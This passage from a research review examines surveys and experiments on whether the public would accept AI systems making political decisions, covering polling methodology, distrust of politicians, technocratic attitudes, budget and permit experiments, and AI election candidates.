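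| AI taking politicians' decisions or standing for election | König, published 2022 | 1,115 people in Germany | 10% at or above the midpoint of the scale |
| AI or robots taking decisions for politicians | Pickering and colleagues, November 2024 | 990 people in the UK, 2,117 in Japan | Average support, from 1 to 5: UK 1.40, Japan 2.21 |
| An AI controlling most public policy decisions | Rasmussen Reports, autumn 2025 | 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39 | 41% for, 49% against |
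| Whether AI should ever decide the rules everyone lives under | Collective Intelligence Project, Round 9 | As above | 65.8% said never |
| How much weight AI should have in public decisions | Haesevoets and colleagues, 2024 | UK respondents in three studies | Considerably less than politicians, citizens or experts |
| How they would most like community decisions handled | Collective Intelligence Project, Round 9 | As above | 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them |

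Germans' answers depended heavily on the question. In IE University's 2021 survey, 46% of Germans favoured reducing the number of human members of parliament and giving their seats to an AI. König asked Germans about AI making decisions in place of politicians or competing in elections, without mentioning a smaller parliament, and only 10% scored at or above the midpoint of the scale.

### Who takes part

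Most of these pollsters used online panels, groups of people who sign up to answer surveys, often for small rewards. A company can match its panel to the population by age and sex, as IE University's suppliers did, but matching it by comfort with technology is harder. People who answer surveys online are probably more comfortable with computers than people who never go online, so the panels may overstate support for AI.

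A margin of error does not account for this problem, because it covers only random variation in who gets picked. If a pollster picked 250 people at random and half said yes, the real figure could easily be 6 points higher or lower. IE University's 2021 survey had about 250 people per country, so a gap of a few points between two countries could just be chance, though the gap between Spain and the UK is far too big to dismiss as chance.

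Another problem with the Global Dialogues, which the Collective Intelligence Project acknowledges, is that participants are mostly urban and used to digital tools, and 67% are under 35. A sample this young could overstate support for AI if younger people favor it more. As an invented example, suppose that 45% of people under 35 thought AI would decide better than their representatives, but only 20% of older people did. This sample would then give a result of 37%, while a country where a third of adults were under 35 would give 28%.

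The Chinese results are hard to compare with the rest because voters in China don't directly elect the national parliament. They would lose much less than Spanish voters if an algorithm took some of its seats, so the 75% in favour may include many people who thought they had little to lose.

### How the question affects the answer

Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, especially if they have no firm view, which survey researchers call agreement bias. If 25 people in 100 really think that AI would decide better than their representatives, and another 12 agree out of habit, the pollster will report 37%. To detect this bias, she could ask half the sample whether representatives would decide better than AI, because habitual agreers would say yes to that too. She could also ask people to choose between several arrangements, as the Collective Intelligence Project did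 for community decisions. That question format may be one reason so few of its respondents chose an AI.

Leaving out a "don't know" option can also inflate support. In 2021, IE University's question about parliamentary seats offered only four answers, from strongly in favour to strongly against. Other questions in the same survey offered "I don't know", and between 11% and 41% of Europeans chose it. If 11% had chosen it on the seats question, drawn evenly from both sides, support would have dropped from 51% to about 45%, too low to support the university's announcement that one in two Europeans wanted to replace their MPs.

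The answers are also hypothetical. Many respondents had probably never thought about giving an AI authority over laws, so they had to imagine the arrangement on the spot, partly from the pollsters' description. IE University described an algorithm that would maximise each person's interests. Anyone who accepts this description is agreeing to a system they assume will work, and may not ask how one algorithm could maximise the interests of both a landlord and a tenant.

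Neither IE University nor Rasmussen told respondents who would build the AI system or who could alter it. A real proposal would have a price, a supplier and opponents who had found its mistakes. Support might fall once people knew these details, although a government that had run a successful trial might win over some doubters.

### Fear of AI alongside support for it

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. This seems hard to reconcile with the 41% of young likely voters who would give an AI control of most policy.

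The two polls covered different groups, eleven months apart, and young voters may be less worried than older people. But if 73% of young voters were also concerned, at least 14% would have to hold both views, since 73% and 41% add up to 114%.

A person can fear some future AI systems and still support the well-behaved one that a pollster describes. She may also be more afraid of people than of machines. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Someone who expects politicians to misuse AI might see rule by a neutral machine as safer.

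She would still have to trust whoever made the machine, and in the same poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Agnew reports that 56.6% of Global Dialogues participants trusted AI chatbots, but only 34.6% trusted the companies behind them. It would be harder to trust an AI without trusting its maker if the AI were governing.

### How many people are willing

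Just over a third of a young, online international sample think that AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives. Many who judge AI more competent would still not give it the final say, and only 3.7% of the sample would choose an AI to decide for them.

Rasmussen's 41% is the best figure for support for an actual transfer of power, but it covers only likely US voters under 40. Support is lower in wider samples when researchers ask plainly about AI making politicians' decisions. In Germany, 10% were at or above the midpoint of the scale, and in the UK nearly four in five rejected the idea outright. A rough estimate is that between a tenth and a third of adults in Western democracies would say they support such a handover, with a higher share among the young.

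Fewer people are strongly in favour. In 2021, 16% of Europeans strongly supported giving parliamentary seats to an AI, and in 2025, 21% of young American voters strongly supported letting an AI make most policy decisions. In a referendum, these people would be the most likely to keep their view through a hostile campaign, but they would need many others to join them to win.

The polls are much weaker evidence of how many people would go along with a handover they had not chosen. In Round 9 of the Global Dialogues, 48.7% of participants said one of the main things stopping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. People who feel this way might oppose rule by AI in a survey and still do nothing to prevent it.

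## Who is willing, and whether distrust of politicians explains it

People might accept rule by AI because they have given up on politicians. Pallavi Aiyar's article in The Jakarta Post starts from this disillusionment, describing elected politicians as some of the most despised and least trusted public figures. People who promote AI candidates also exploit this distrust. The Loop's *Chatbot politicians* reports that Michihito Matsuda, who developed a robot politician for Tama in Tokyo, praised the robot and called humans corrupt and "stupid".

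If this explanation is right, people who distrust politicians should be more willing than others to replace them with AI. Researchers have checked this in three countries. Distrustful people were slightly more accepting in Germany, slightly less accepting in Japan, and about as accepting as everyone else in the UK.

### Stealth democracy

The idea that people would gladly leave government to someone else is much older than the current interest in AI. In *Stealth Democracy*, the American political scientists Hibbing and Theiss-Morse argue that "the last thing people want" is more involvement in political decisions. They think many citizens would prefer a government whose workings they never have to notice, as long as it would listen if they ever asked for something.

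Theiss-Morse (2002), in *The Perils of Voice and The Desire for Stealth Democracy*, gives the main results of their 1998 survey of Americans:

- 86% thought politicians would do more good if they would "stop talking and just take action".
- 60% agreed that what people call compromise is "really just selling out on one's principles".
- Nearly a third agreed that the government would run better if it left decisions to successful business people.
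- A similar share would leave decisions to "non-elected, independent experts" rather than politicians or the people.

Nearly half agreed with at least one of the last two statements.

Theiss-Morse thinks these answers come partly from a mistake about how much people agree. Eighty per cent of respondents believed that Americans broadly agreed on the country's most important problem, but only 6.5% named crime, the most common answer. People who think everyone wants the same things see no honest reason for politicians to argue, so they conclude that special interests are behind the arguments. Governing then looks to them like a management job that any competent and unselfish person could do.

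People who think this way object to politicians' motives more than to their lack of skill. In an experiment by Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, people who could tell a self-interested decision-maker what they wanted were much more upset by the outcome than people who had no say. Theiss-Morse concludes that the public is surprisingly open to giving power to any elite that doesn't seem particularly selfish.

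An AI system has no salary or re-election campaign, so it might seem to have nothing to gain from its decisions, although the company that owns it may gain a lot. But Theiss-Morse's respondents also wanted decision-makers who understood ordinary people because they were ordinary people themselves, and that condition would be harder for an AI to meet.

A later study, *Are Stealth Democrats Really Committed to Democracy?* (2022), casts doubt on whether stealth democrats want neutral rulers. In November 2018, researchers put three of the statements (on experts, compromise and taking action) to 1,500 Americans, and nearly one in four strongly favoured stealth democracy. On a scale of support from 0 to 1, people who were most uncomfortable with political arguments scored 0.08 higher than those who were least uncomfortable. But the strongest supporters of leaders who would attack rivals and bend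 the rules for "people like you" scored 0.38 higher than the weakest.

Many people who say they are tired of political bickering may therefore want their own side to win it. An AI that treated everyone alike would disappoint them.

### People who want experts in charge

Stealth democrats want to be left alone, whereas people with technocratic attitudes want experts to decide on the basis of evidence. *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts* (Bertsou and Caramani, 2020) measured technocratic attitudes in nine European countries. It counted respondents as technocratic if they valued expertise, thought leaders should know better than the public, and disliked party politics. About 12% fitted this profile, with higher shares in Southern and Eastern Europe.

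Bertsou, Caramani and Koedam repeated the exercise in *The Ideological Profile of the Technocratic Citizen* with 9,006 people in seven European countries, the United States and Australia. They grouped respondents by their pattern of answers and classed 16.3% as technocratic, with national shares ranging from 12.1% in the United States to 22.6% in Greece and Italy. The table compares this group with populists, who want ordinary people to make the big decisions, and with "party democrats", who are more comfortable with parties and elected politicians. Scores run from 1 to 7.

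| Attitude | One of the statements used to measure it | Technocrats | Populists | Party democrats | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | "The problems facing my country require experts to solve them." | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Elitism | "Ordinary people don't know what policies are good for them." | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Anti-politics | "Political parties do more harm than good to society." | 4.8 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
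| Populism | "The people, not the politicians, should make our most important policy decisions." | 4.3 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 4.9 |

Technocrats are no more hostile to politics than the average respondent, at 4.8. They trust politics less than party democrats do, but more than populists do. So being fed up with politicians does not fully explain why people want experts to govern. Populists are the most fed up, and they want experts just as much, but they also want the public to have the last word.

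These surveys were about human experts. Someone who would let a panel of economists set interest rates might not let an AI set them, so researchers had to ask about AI separately.

### The UK and Japan

In their 2024 survey, Pickering and colleagues asked people in the UK and Japan how far they would support two uses of AI in politics over the next few years, from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). Average support for "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" was 2.12 in the UK and 2.48 in Japan, and almost half of UK respondents gave it the lowest score. Support for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" was lower, at 1.40 in the UK and 2.21 in Japan.

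The researchers then used regression, a method that estimates how each characteristic relates to support when the others stay the same. These are their estimates for replacing politicians:

| Characteristic | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government (per point, 1 to 7) | −0.01 (no clear link) | +0.03 |
| Age (per year) | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Being a woman rather than a man | −0.06 (no clear link) | −0.17 |
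| Having a university degree | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Political ideology (per point to the right, 0 to 10) | +0.04 | −0.02 (no clear link) |
| Agreeing that "AI scares me" (per point, 1 to 7) | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Agreeing that AI is beneficial (per point, 1 to 7) | +0.08 | +0.07 |
| Knowing how AI can help them (per point, 1 to 7) | +0.05 | +0.16 |

A Japanese voter with the highest trust in the government would score about 0.18 points higher on support for replacing politicians than an otherwise identical voter with the lowest trust (six steps of 0.03). The difference is small, but it runs in the opposite direction from what the distrust explanation predicts.

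People's feelings about AI matter more. In either country, a voter at the top of the scale for fear of AI would score about half a point lower than one at the bottom. In Japan, the gap between people who are most and least sure how AI can help them is almost a full point.

Young people are more willing in both Britain and Japan. Men are also more willing than women in both countries, but in Britain most of that gap disappears after controlling for attitudes to AI, which suggests that women's greater wariness of the technology explains much of it. Graduates in both countries are less willing to let AI replace politicians, though British graduates are more willing than other Britons to let it help politicians.

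Britons on the right are more supportive than those on the left. Pickering and colleagues suggest that right-wing Britons may associate AI with economic growth, but admit this is speculation. They also say that support in Japan is higher on the left, although their estimates show no clear link between political leaning and support there.

The British result on trust is weaker evidence than the Japanese one because nearly four in five British respondents gave the lowest possible answer. That leaves little room for distrustful people to differ from the rest, so a real effect of trust would be hard to see. Even in Japan, all the measured characteristics together account for only about an eighth of the variation in support.

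### Germany and the wish to get what one wants

König asked Germans a similar question and also asked what democracy should be like. People who valued open disagreement and the chance to keep challenging decisions were the least willing to let AI replace politicians. This was the strongest link between any view of democracy and support for replacement.

Technocratic views made no clear difference, which surprised König because theorists had often described rule by AI as a form of technocracy. A possible explanation is that people who want experts to govern are thinking of human experts. They may also want to be able to check that policy follows the evidence, and worry that AI can make decisions harder to question. Bertsou and others raise this concern in a chapter summarised by Pournaras and colleagues.

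Populists were less willing than others to accept AI systems replacing politicians. This seems to count against the distrust explanation, since populists are the people most hostile to politicians. But they also want politics to carry out the will of the people as directly as possible, and an AI system is hardly less remote from the people than a minister is.

Acceptance was higher among two other groups. People in the first think that all preferences are equally valid and that politics should satisfy them as directly as possible. People in the second are happy to leave governing to professional politicians, who they think need neither firm convictions nor much public attention. König concludes that people accept AI in high politics if they believe that "whatever works is fine if only it accommodates citizens' demands".

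The second group closely resembles Theiss-Morse's stealth democrats, except that König measured their views separately from any dislike of politicians. People can apparently be willing to leave government to an AI without being angry at anyone, perhaps just because they don't want to deal with politics.

König also tested distrust directly and found no clear link between acceptance and an index of discontent with how politicians represent citizens, the measure closest to the popular explanation. But people who were dissatisfied with how democracy works were slightly more willing to replace politicians with AI, and so were people with less trust in institutions when König tested that trust on its own. These two results point in the direction the distrust explanation predicts, so König's view that the findings contradict the idea that political discontent explains support for AI is a little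 too strong. The findings show that discontent is at most a small part of the explanation in Germany.

### How distrust could push people both ways

The three countries' results are easier to reconcile if distrust of politicians has two opposite effects. Someone who thinks ministers are corrupt has a reason to want them replaced. But those ministers would probably choose the AI system, pay for it and decide its instructions, so she also has a reason to distrust it. The two effects might roughly cancel out in the UK, while the wish to replace ministers might be slightly stronger in Germany and distrust of the AI system slightly stronger in Japan.

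Other research supports the second effect. Biały and colleagues describe a study of government AI projects in which information about ethical AI hardly changed people's trust or support. Existing trust in government or in AI was a better predictor. Pickering and colleagues likewise found that Britons who trusted the government were more willing to let AI help members of parliament, but trust made no clear difference to support for replacing them. This makes sense if trust mainly reassures people about how politicians will use AI, since that gives them no obvious reason to want politicians replaced.

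The researchers also measured different kinds of trust. Pickering and colleagues asked about trust in government, while König's measure covered parliament, the courts, the federal government, parties and public administration. A person who trusts judges and civil servants but despises every party leader would look fairly trusting on König's scale.

The best evidence for the distrust explanation is that participants in the Global Dialogues trusted chatbots more than politicians, but this does not seem to be enough to make people want rule by AI. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that 58% trusted their chatbot and 28% trusted elected officials, so at least 30% trusted their chatbot but not elected officials. In a later round, only 3.7% of participants chose rule by AI.

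Trusting a chatbot as an adviser is easier than trusting it to govern, because people can ignore bad advice about their pensions but not a law that cuts them. The two percentages also don't show whether the people who distrust officials are the ones who would accept rule by AI. To find that out, researchers need to compare individuals, as König and Pickering et al. did.

### Correlation and cause

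Those comparisons still can't show what distrust causes. Some people are trusting by temperament and may trust both the government and an AI. They would make trust in government appear to increase acceptance of AI, even if it had no effect. Pickering and colleagues partly accounted for this by asking respondents how much they trusted other people, but they make no causal claims.

Views of AI can also change views of politics. *Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy*, a study from LMU Munich and the University of Vienna, analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries and found that those who thought AI replaces more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy. Experiments with about 1,200 people each in the UK and the United States indicated that this view of AI was causing the dissatisfaction. LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward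 democracy* (2026) notes that these effects occur even though AI has so far had only a limited effect on the job market.

Fear of AI could hide a real effect of distrust. Suppose a warehouse worker fears that AI will take his job, and this makes him unhappier with democracy and also makes him oppose AI in government. If many people are like him, unhappy citizens will look hostile to rule by AI, even if being let down by politicians pushes some people towards it. The Japanese figures fit this possibility. The link between trust in government and support for replacement was 0.05 per point before Pickering and colleagues accounted for attitudes to AI, and 0.03 afterwards. A better measure of those attitudes might shrink it further.

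To separate cause from correlation, researchers would have to change people's trust and measure the effect, or follow the same people as their trust changes. Kelly (2025) did both for a related question in *Political distrust and preferences for regime type*, using data that tracked countries and individuals over time and an experiment on about 5,000 Americans. Kelly concluded that distrust makes people less supportive of democracy and more supportive of authoritarian rule.

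Kelly's result is a good reason not to dismiss the distrust explanation. If distrust can turn people against elected government, it might also make some of them consider an AI. But they could instead favor a strong leader, more referendums or a panel of experts, and Kelly reports that recent research found no alternative that distrustful people consistently prefer. *Why Real Citizens Would Turn to Artificial Leaders* (Spatola and Macdorman, 2021) provides some experimental support for the distrust explanation. It tested anxiety and disappointment as reasons to accept artificial leaders.

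A larger experiment could test both effects of distrust at once. Researchers would give half the participants a true report of politicians abusing their office and the other half an unrelated article, and check that the report had lowered trust. They would then describe an AI system with the final say over the national budget, telling half of each group that the cabinet controls its instructions and the other half that an independent body does. Participants would choose between this system, the existing parliament, a panel of human experts and a strong leader, so that distrustful people could reject politicians without having to choose AI.

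If people turn to AI to escape politicians, the report should increase support for the independent system much more than for the one the cabinet controls. If it increases support for both equally, people may not be thinking about who controls the AI. If it instead increases support for the experts or the strong leader, distrust of politicians would be a poor explanation for wanting rule by AI, however much that distrust reduced support for parliament. The researchers should also question the same people again months later, because anger about a scandal can fade quickly, while a handover could last for decades.

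## What raises or lowers acceptance in experiments

Researchers can test what causes acceptance with randomised survey experiments, in which a computer randomly assigns each participant one of several descriptions of an AI system. With enough participants, the groups will be much alike in age, politics, trust and traits nobody measured, so if one group rates the system clearly higher, the description must be the reason. Polls can't show causes in this way. But participants' answers in these experiments are still hypothetical, and years of living under a system might change their minds in either direction.

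### Letting an AI set the EU budget

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, tested something close to an AI budget system. In April 2019, 572 Germans read about 250 words on how the EU divides up its annual budget. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending, but there were three accounts of who had decided on it:

- Politicians: the European Commission drafts the budget, then national governments and the European Parliament debate and amend it, as they do now.
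- AI: a system calculates the best way to divide the money within a few hours. The EU's Court of Auditors checks the result, and the Commission's president and budget commissioner receive it for signature.
- Both: the AI calculates a budget, which the politicians then debate and amend.

Participants rated the process and its results from 1 to 5.

| What they rated | Politicians | AI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
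| Input legitimacy: citizens could take part and have influence | 1.90 | 1.45 | 1.66 |
| Throughput legitimacy: the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate | 2.92 | 2.55 | 2.84 |
| Output legitimacy: the budget would achieve goals such as protecting the environment | 3.37 | 3.18 | 3.31 |
| Output legitimacy: they accepted and agreed with the decision | 3.15 | 2.67 | 3.12 |

The AI scored slightly lower than the politicians on every measure. On a standardised scale where 0.1 is usually considered small and 0.3 medium, the gap was 0.25 for input legitimacy and between 0.11 and 0.15 for the other measures.

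Starke and Lünich found that people thought the same budget was less likely to achieve its goals if an AI had chosen it than if politicians had, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Good results may therefore not win people over, because people's opinion of the results depends partly on who they think is responsible.

Giving politicians the final say removed most of the penalty. When they debated and amended the AI's proposal, people rated the process and results about as highly as when politicians did everything. Only input legitimacy was clearly lower, even though parliament could still change the budget. Perhaps people felt that the first draft already determines much of the outcome.

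The experiment can't show how much of the penalty was due to AI itself, because the AI version also removed the parliamentary debate. People might have been just as unhappy with a panel of economists whose budget went straight to the Commission for signature. The participants were unpaid volunteers, 59% of them with a tertiary education, and they answered more than three years before ChatGPT came out.

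### Why benefits can leave people feeling less in control

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) uses principal-agent theory to explain the public's unease about government use of AI. The theory deals with what happens when a principal gives a task to an agent it can't fully supervise. If a tax office uses AI to check returns, the AI is the agent and the office is the principal, acting for the public. In this model, the AI has no selfish reasons to neglect the work, as a human agent might, but biased data or a badly specified goal can still make it work against what the office wants.

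A principal normally keeps control by checking the agent's work, objecting to mistakes and, if all else fails, finding another agent. Wuttke and colleagues think AI makes each of these harder, and describe three tensions:

- Assessability is whether people can tell how the system reaches its decisions. The tax office may know that the AI flagged a return but not why.
- Contestability is whether people can challenge a decision and get it changed. A right to human review may exist only on paper.
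- Dependency sets in when the government can no longer do the work without the system, for example because the tax inspectors have left.

A more capable agent is more useful but harder for a less expert principal to correct. Wuttke and colleagues therefore predict "failure by success". AI would bring real improvements at first, so governments would use more of it. As it spread, people would notice that they couldn't check it, challenge it or do without it, and they would turn against it.

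In an experiment on how people react to these three tensions, 1,198 people in the UK read about tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. For each area, participants were randomly assigned to read about human officials doing the work, an AI doing it with clear benefits, or the same AI and benefits plus a paragraph on one of the tensions.

Reading about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised the sense of losing control from 4.14 to about 4.5. People can apparently think a government is doing a better job and still feel they have less say over it.

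The paragraphs about problems had a much larger effect. The sense of losing control rose to 5.43 for dependency, 5.43 for assessability and 5.36 for contestability, and trust fell below its level for human officials. Of those who read about human officials, 45.4% felt a lack of control, compared with 81.6% of those who read about dependency. The paper also gives 45.4% as the share of the human-officials group who wanted more AI in government, which may be a coincidence or a copying error, but the average scores show the same large rise in the sense of losing control. About two-thirds of those who read about any of the problems wanted the state to use less AI.

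These results support one part of the "failure by success" prediction, that people dislike the problems when they hear about them, even if they have just read about the benefits. They don't show that people will start to notice the problems as AI spreads. Someone who has received her tax refund in two days every year for ten years may never wonder whether the tax office could manage without AI. La Boétie would have expected custom to make her less critical over time.

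The three problems also had similar effects, so people may have been reacting to bad news in general. A paragraph about human officials who lose files and ignore complaints might have lowered their trust as well. Wuttke and colleagues also didn't test whether solving a problem would restore trust, for instance by keeping enough trained inspectors to take over.

### Accuracy, cost and the right to appeal

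Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) tested safeguards in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*. In December 2019 they showed 2,143 people in the UK pairs of systems for processing work visas and parking permits, and asked which they preferred. They varied the features of each system at random (a conjoint experiment) to estimate how much each feature changed the chance of people choosing a system.

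The table gives these changes in percentage points. Officials had little discretion over who got a permit in one parking task and a lot in the other, because permits there depended on need and caring responsibilities.

| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the algorithm's decisions are correct, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
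| Each application costs £100, not £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Nobody can appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| A private company, not the government, develops the algorithm | −5 | not tested | not tested |
| Nobody can get information on how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Officials make 75% of the decision, not none of it | +4 | +3 (weak evidence) | +1 (no clear effect) |

People cared more about accuracy, cost and appeals than about how much of the decision an official made. Adding officials also did little to make up for other faults. An inaccurate system was about as unpopular with a lot of human involvement as with none. Every system in the experiment used AI, so the results don't show how many people would have preferred no AI at all.

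Another experiment casts some doubt on whether a right to appeal raises acceptance. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 739 people in the UK whether they would want an AI or a public servant to decide claims for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. They told some participants that claimants could seek redress if they felt a rejection was unfair. These participants believed it but were not clearly more willing to let the AI decide.

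The two results may be compatible. In Horvath and colleagues' experiment, people often saw a system with appeals beside one without, so the lack of appeals was hard to overlook. In the welfare experiment, people who read nothing about redress may have assumed it existed. If so, a government would lose more support by taking away a right to appeal than it could gain by advertising one.

Dong and colleagues also measured how many mistakes people would tolerate for a faster decision. For each week saved, Britons accepted on average about 5 percentage points more wrongful rejections, and Americans about 2.4. The normal wait was four weeks in the British study and eight in the American one, so a week was a larger share of the wait for Britons, which may explain the difference. When the AI and public servants were equally fast and accurate, Britons slightly preferred the public servants.

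People claiming benefits were less willing to let an AI decide than people who weren't, by about 6 points out of 100 in both countries. Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants were, even when paid for correct guesses. If a public ever voted on such a system, most voters would not be claimants and might wrongly believe that claimants were happy with it.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

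Psychologists have found both a bias against algorithms and a bias in their favour. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that people who have seen an algorithm make forecasts often choose a human forecaster instead, even if they saw the algorithm do better. This happens because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. An AI that set budgets might therefore lose support after one bad forecast that voters would forgive in a finance minister.

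*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, on tasks such as forecasting how popular songs would be and whether people would be attracted to each other. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Members of parliament and treasury officials might be similarly reluctant, since they would be comparing the AI's judgement with their own.

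*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, offers a way to reconcile these findings. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and that the decision didn't need to consider individual circumstances. This preference was fairly small, at 0.27 standard deviations. If either condition was missing, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnoses.

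Other evidence broadly fits this account. *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Orbán and Stefkovics, 2025) found that people trusted decisions more when humans were involved, except for financial investment, where a good forecast may seem more important than individual circumstances.

By this reasoning, people should object less to an AI that sets a national budget than to one that decides their own welfare claim, because a budget doesn't deal with anyone individually. But Starke and Lünich's participants still preferred politicians. Their ratings of the AI's results suggest they may have doubted that it was more capable. They may also have wanted a say in the decision, which matters much more for a budget than for a song forecast.

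If people resist AI mainly because they doubt its capability, acceptance could rise as AI improves, though better AI would do less to win over people who object because they want a say. In a second meta-analysis, covering two decades of experiments on consumers, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found an average aversion to AI of only 0.21 standard deviations. They describe this resistance as rapidly evolving and often a product of how researchers study it. Results from 2015 or 2019 may therefore be a poor guide to how people would react now.

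### Taking part, and accepting defeat

AI can also affect whether people want to take part in politics. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, asked 1,850 Germans about joining organised discussions of political issues. Each participant read about six tasks involved in running such a discussion, three done by humans and three by AI. When AI did the task, people's interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower and their rating of the discussion's quality was 0.29 points lower. Both gaps are small, roughly a seventh and a fifth of a standard deviation.

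People didn't mind AI checking facts, but they were especially wary of it summarising arguments and combining opinions, which researchers often consider its most promising uses. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that an earlier study found people more satisfied with AI mediation than with human mediation, possibly because participants in that study had experienced it rather than just read about it.

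The penalty was concentrated among people who already had doubts about AI. They might avoid a discussion that AI runs, leaving it to people who like the technology. If a government then asked the participants whether AI should have a larger role, it would get a misleadingly favourable answer.

Those who do take part must sometimes accept decisions they dislike, which political scientists call losers' consent. Any system of government needs it because somebody loses almost every vote. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied it with 181 people in the United States. Participants voted on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage, and then always saw a decision that went against them.

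An AI interviewed people and predicted what they would support. Before seeing the decision, some participants explored a display of other people's predicted views, with recordings of those people describing their lives. Participants who used the display trusted the outcome more (by 0.71 standard deviations), understood it better (0.77), and were somewhat more willing to abide by it (0.34), though the evidence for this last effect is weaker. Their views on the proposals hardly changed, so persuasion doesn't seem to explain why they accepted a decision that went against them.

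Some participants had also been interviewed by an AI. This made them feel more heard, but the display raised their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. If they are right, asking people for their views can backfire when the decision goes against those views.

In this experiment, the decisions appeared to come from a majority vote, so the results are not evidence that people would accept rule by AI. The AI only helped people understand each other, and a well-made radio programme might have done the same.

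The experiment also shows how easy it can be to gain people's trust. The researchers chose which profiles each participant saw so that the majority matched the announced decision. Supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a crowd that mostly supported it. Both groups trusted the outcome more after seeing these arranged majorities. A government could do the same to make its decisions seem more legitimate without making them so.

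### From permits to laws

Most of these experiments deal with officials applying rules that others wrote, so the findings carry over only partly to an AI that makes the rules.

Accuracy did the most to win people over to an AI visa system, but it carries over least well to politics, where many decisions have no correct answer. A visa decision can be correct because the law defines who qualifies. No such standard exists for how much to tax inheritance, so no government could honestly promise a lawmaking AI that is right 99% of the time. A government could promise accurate forecasts of what a tax would raise, but voters would still disagree about whether to spend the money on pensions or schools.

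If an AI made laws, the closest equivalent to a right of appeal would be a power to overrule it or repeal its laws. Someone who loses her visa case can ask a tribunal to apply the law properly, but if she thinks the law itself is bad, she needs a parliament that can change it. People would probably value a power to overrule the AI, given how much they disliked permit systems without appeals, but none of these experiments tested it directly. In Starke and Lünich's study, politicians debated and amended the AI's budget themselves, which is a much larger role than holding a veto they might never use.

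Human involvement seems to matter more for making rules than for applying them. It made little difference to people choosing a permit system, but bringing politicians back into EU budget decisions restored most of the lost approval. The experiments differ too much for a precise comparison.

People may need only a little control over an algorithm to accept it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst and colleagues rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. If voters are similar, they might accept an AI deciding 99% of a budget because parliament could move the other 1%.

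## AI candidates, an AI minister and gradual reliance

In a few elections in Japan, Britain and the United States, candidates have promised to govern with the help of AI, but almost all voters chose someone else. Albania's government appointed an AI system as a minister without asking voters. Politicians and voters in many countries have also begun asking chatbots for advice, which requires no election or appointment.

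### AI on the ballot

In each of these elections the legal candidate was a person who promised to rely on an AI system.

| Candidate | Election | Votes | What the AI would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michihito Matsuda | Mayor of Tama, Tokyo, 2018 | 4,013 (about 9%) | Work out fair policies for the city |
| Andrew Gray | UK parliamentary by-election, 2023 | 99 of 36,000 (0.3%) | Find out what constituents wanted |
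| Steve Endacott ("AI Steve") | UK general election, Brighton Pavilion, 2024 | 179 (0.3%) | Talk to constituents and collect their ideas |
| Victor Miller ("VIC") | Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, 2024 | 327 of 11,500 (2.8%) | Make the mayor's decisions |

Matsuda stood again in Tama in 2022 and lost again. Other projects never reached a ballot. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Kayser-Bril describes a 2017 petition to enter Alisa, a Russian virtual assistant, in the 2018 presidential election, and finds no sign that its organiser tried to submit the candidacy. SAM, a New Zealand chatbot which its makers presented as a future representative, became inactive in 2018, two years before the next general election.

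Only Miller came close to offering to hand authority to an AI, saying that his chatbot would decide and he would carry out its decisions. Gray planned to learn what his constituents thought by using Polis, software that groups people by how they vote on each other's statements. Endacott's chatbot was likewise meant to pass residents' views on to him. Neither Gray nor Endacott proposed that an AI should rule, so people who voted against them weren't refusing to be ruled by one.

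The low votes also don't show how many people would tolerate rule by AI. Independent candidates with no party, money or local record usually do badly, and someone who liked the idea of an AI politician still had good reason to vote for a candidate who could win. In the UK survey by Pickering and colleagues, about one person in five gave something other than the lowest possible score to AI taking politicians' decisions, far more than the 0.3% who voted for Gray or Endacott.

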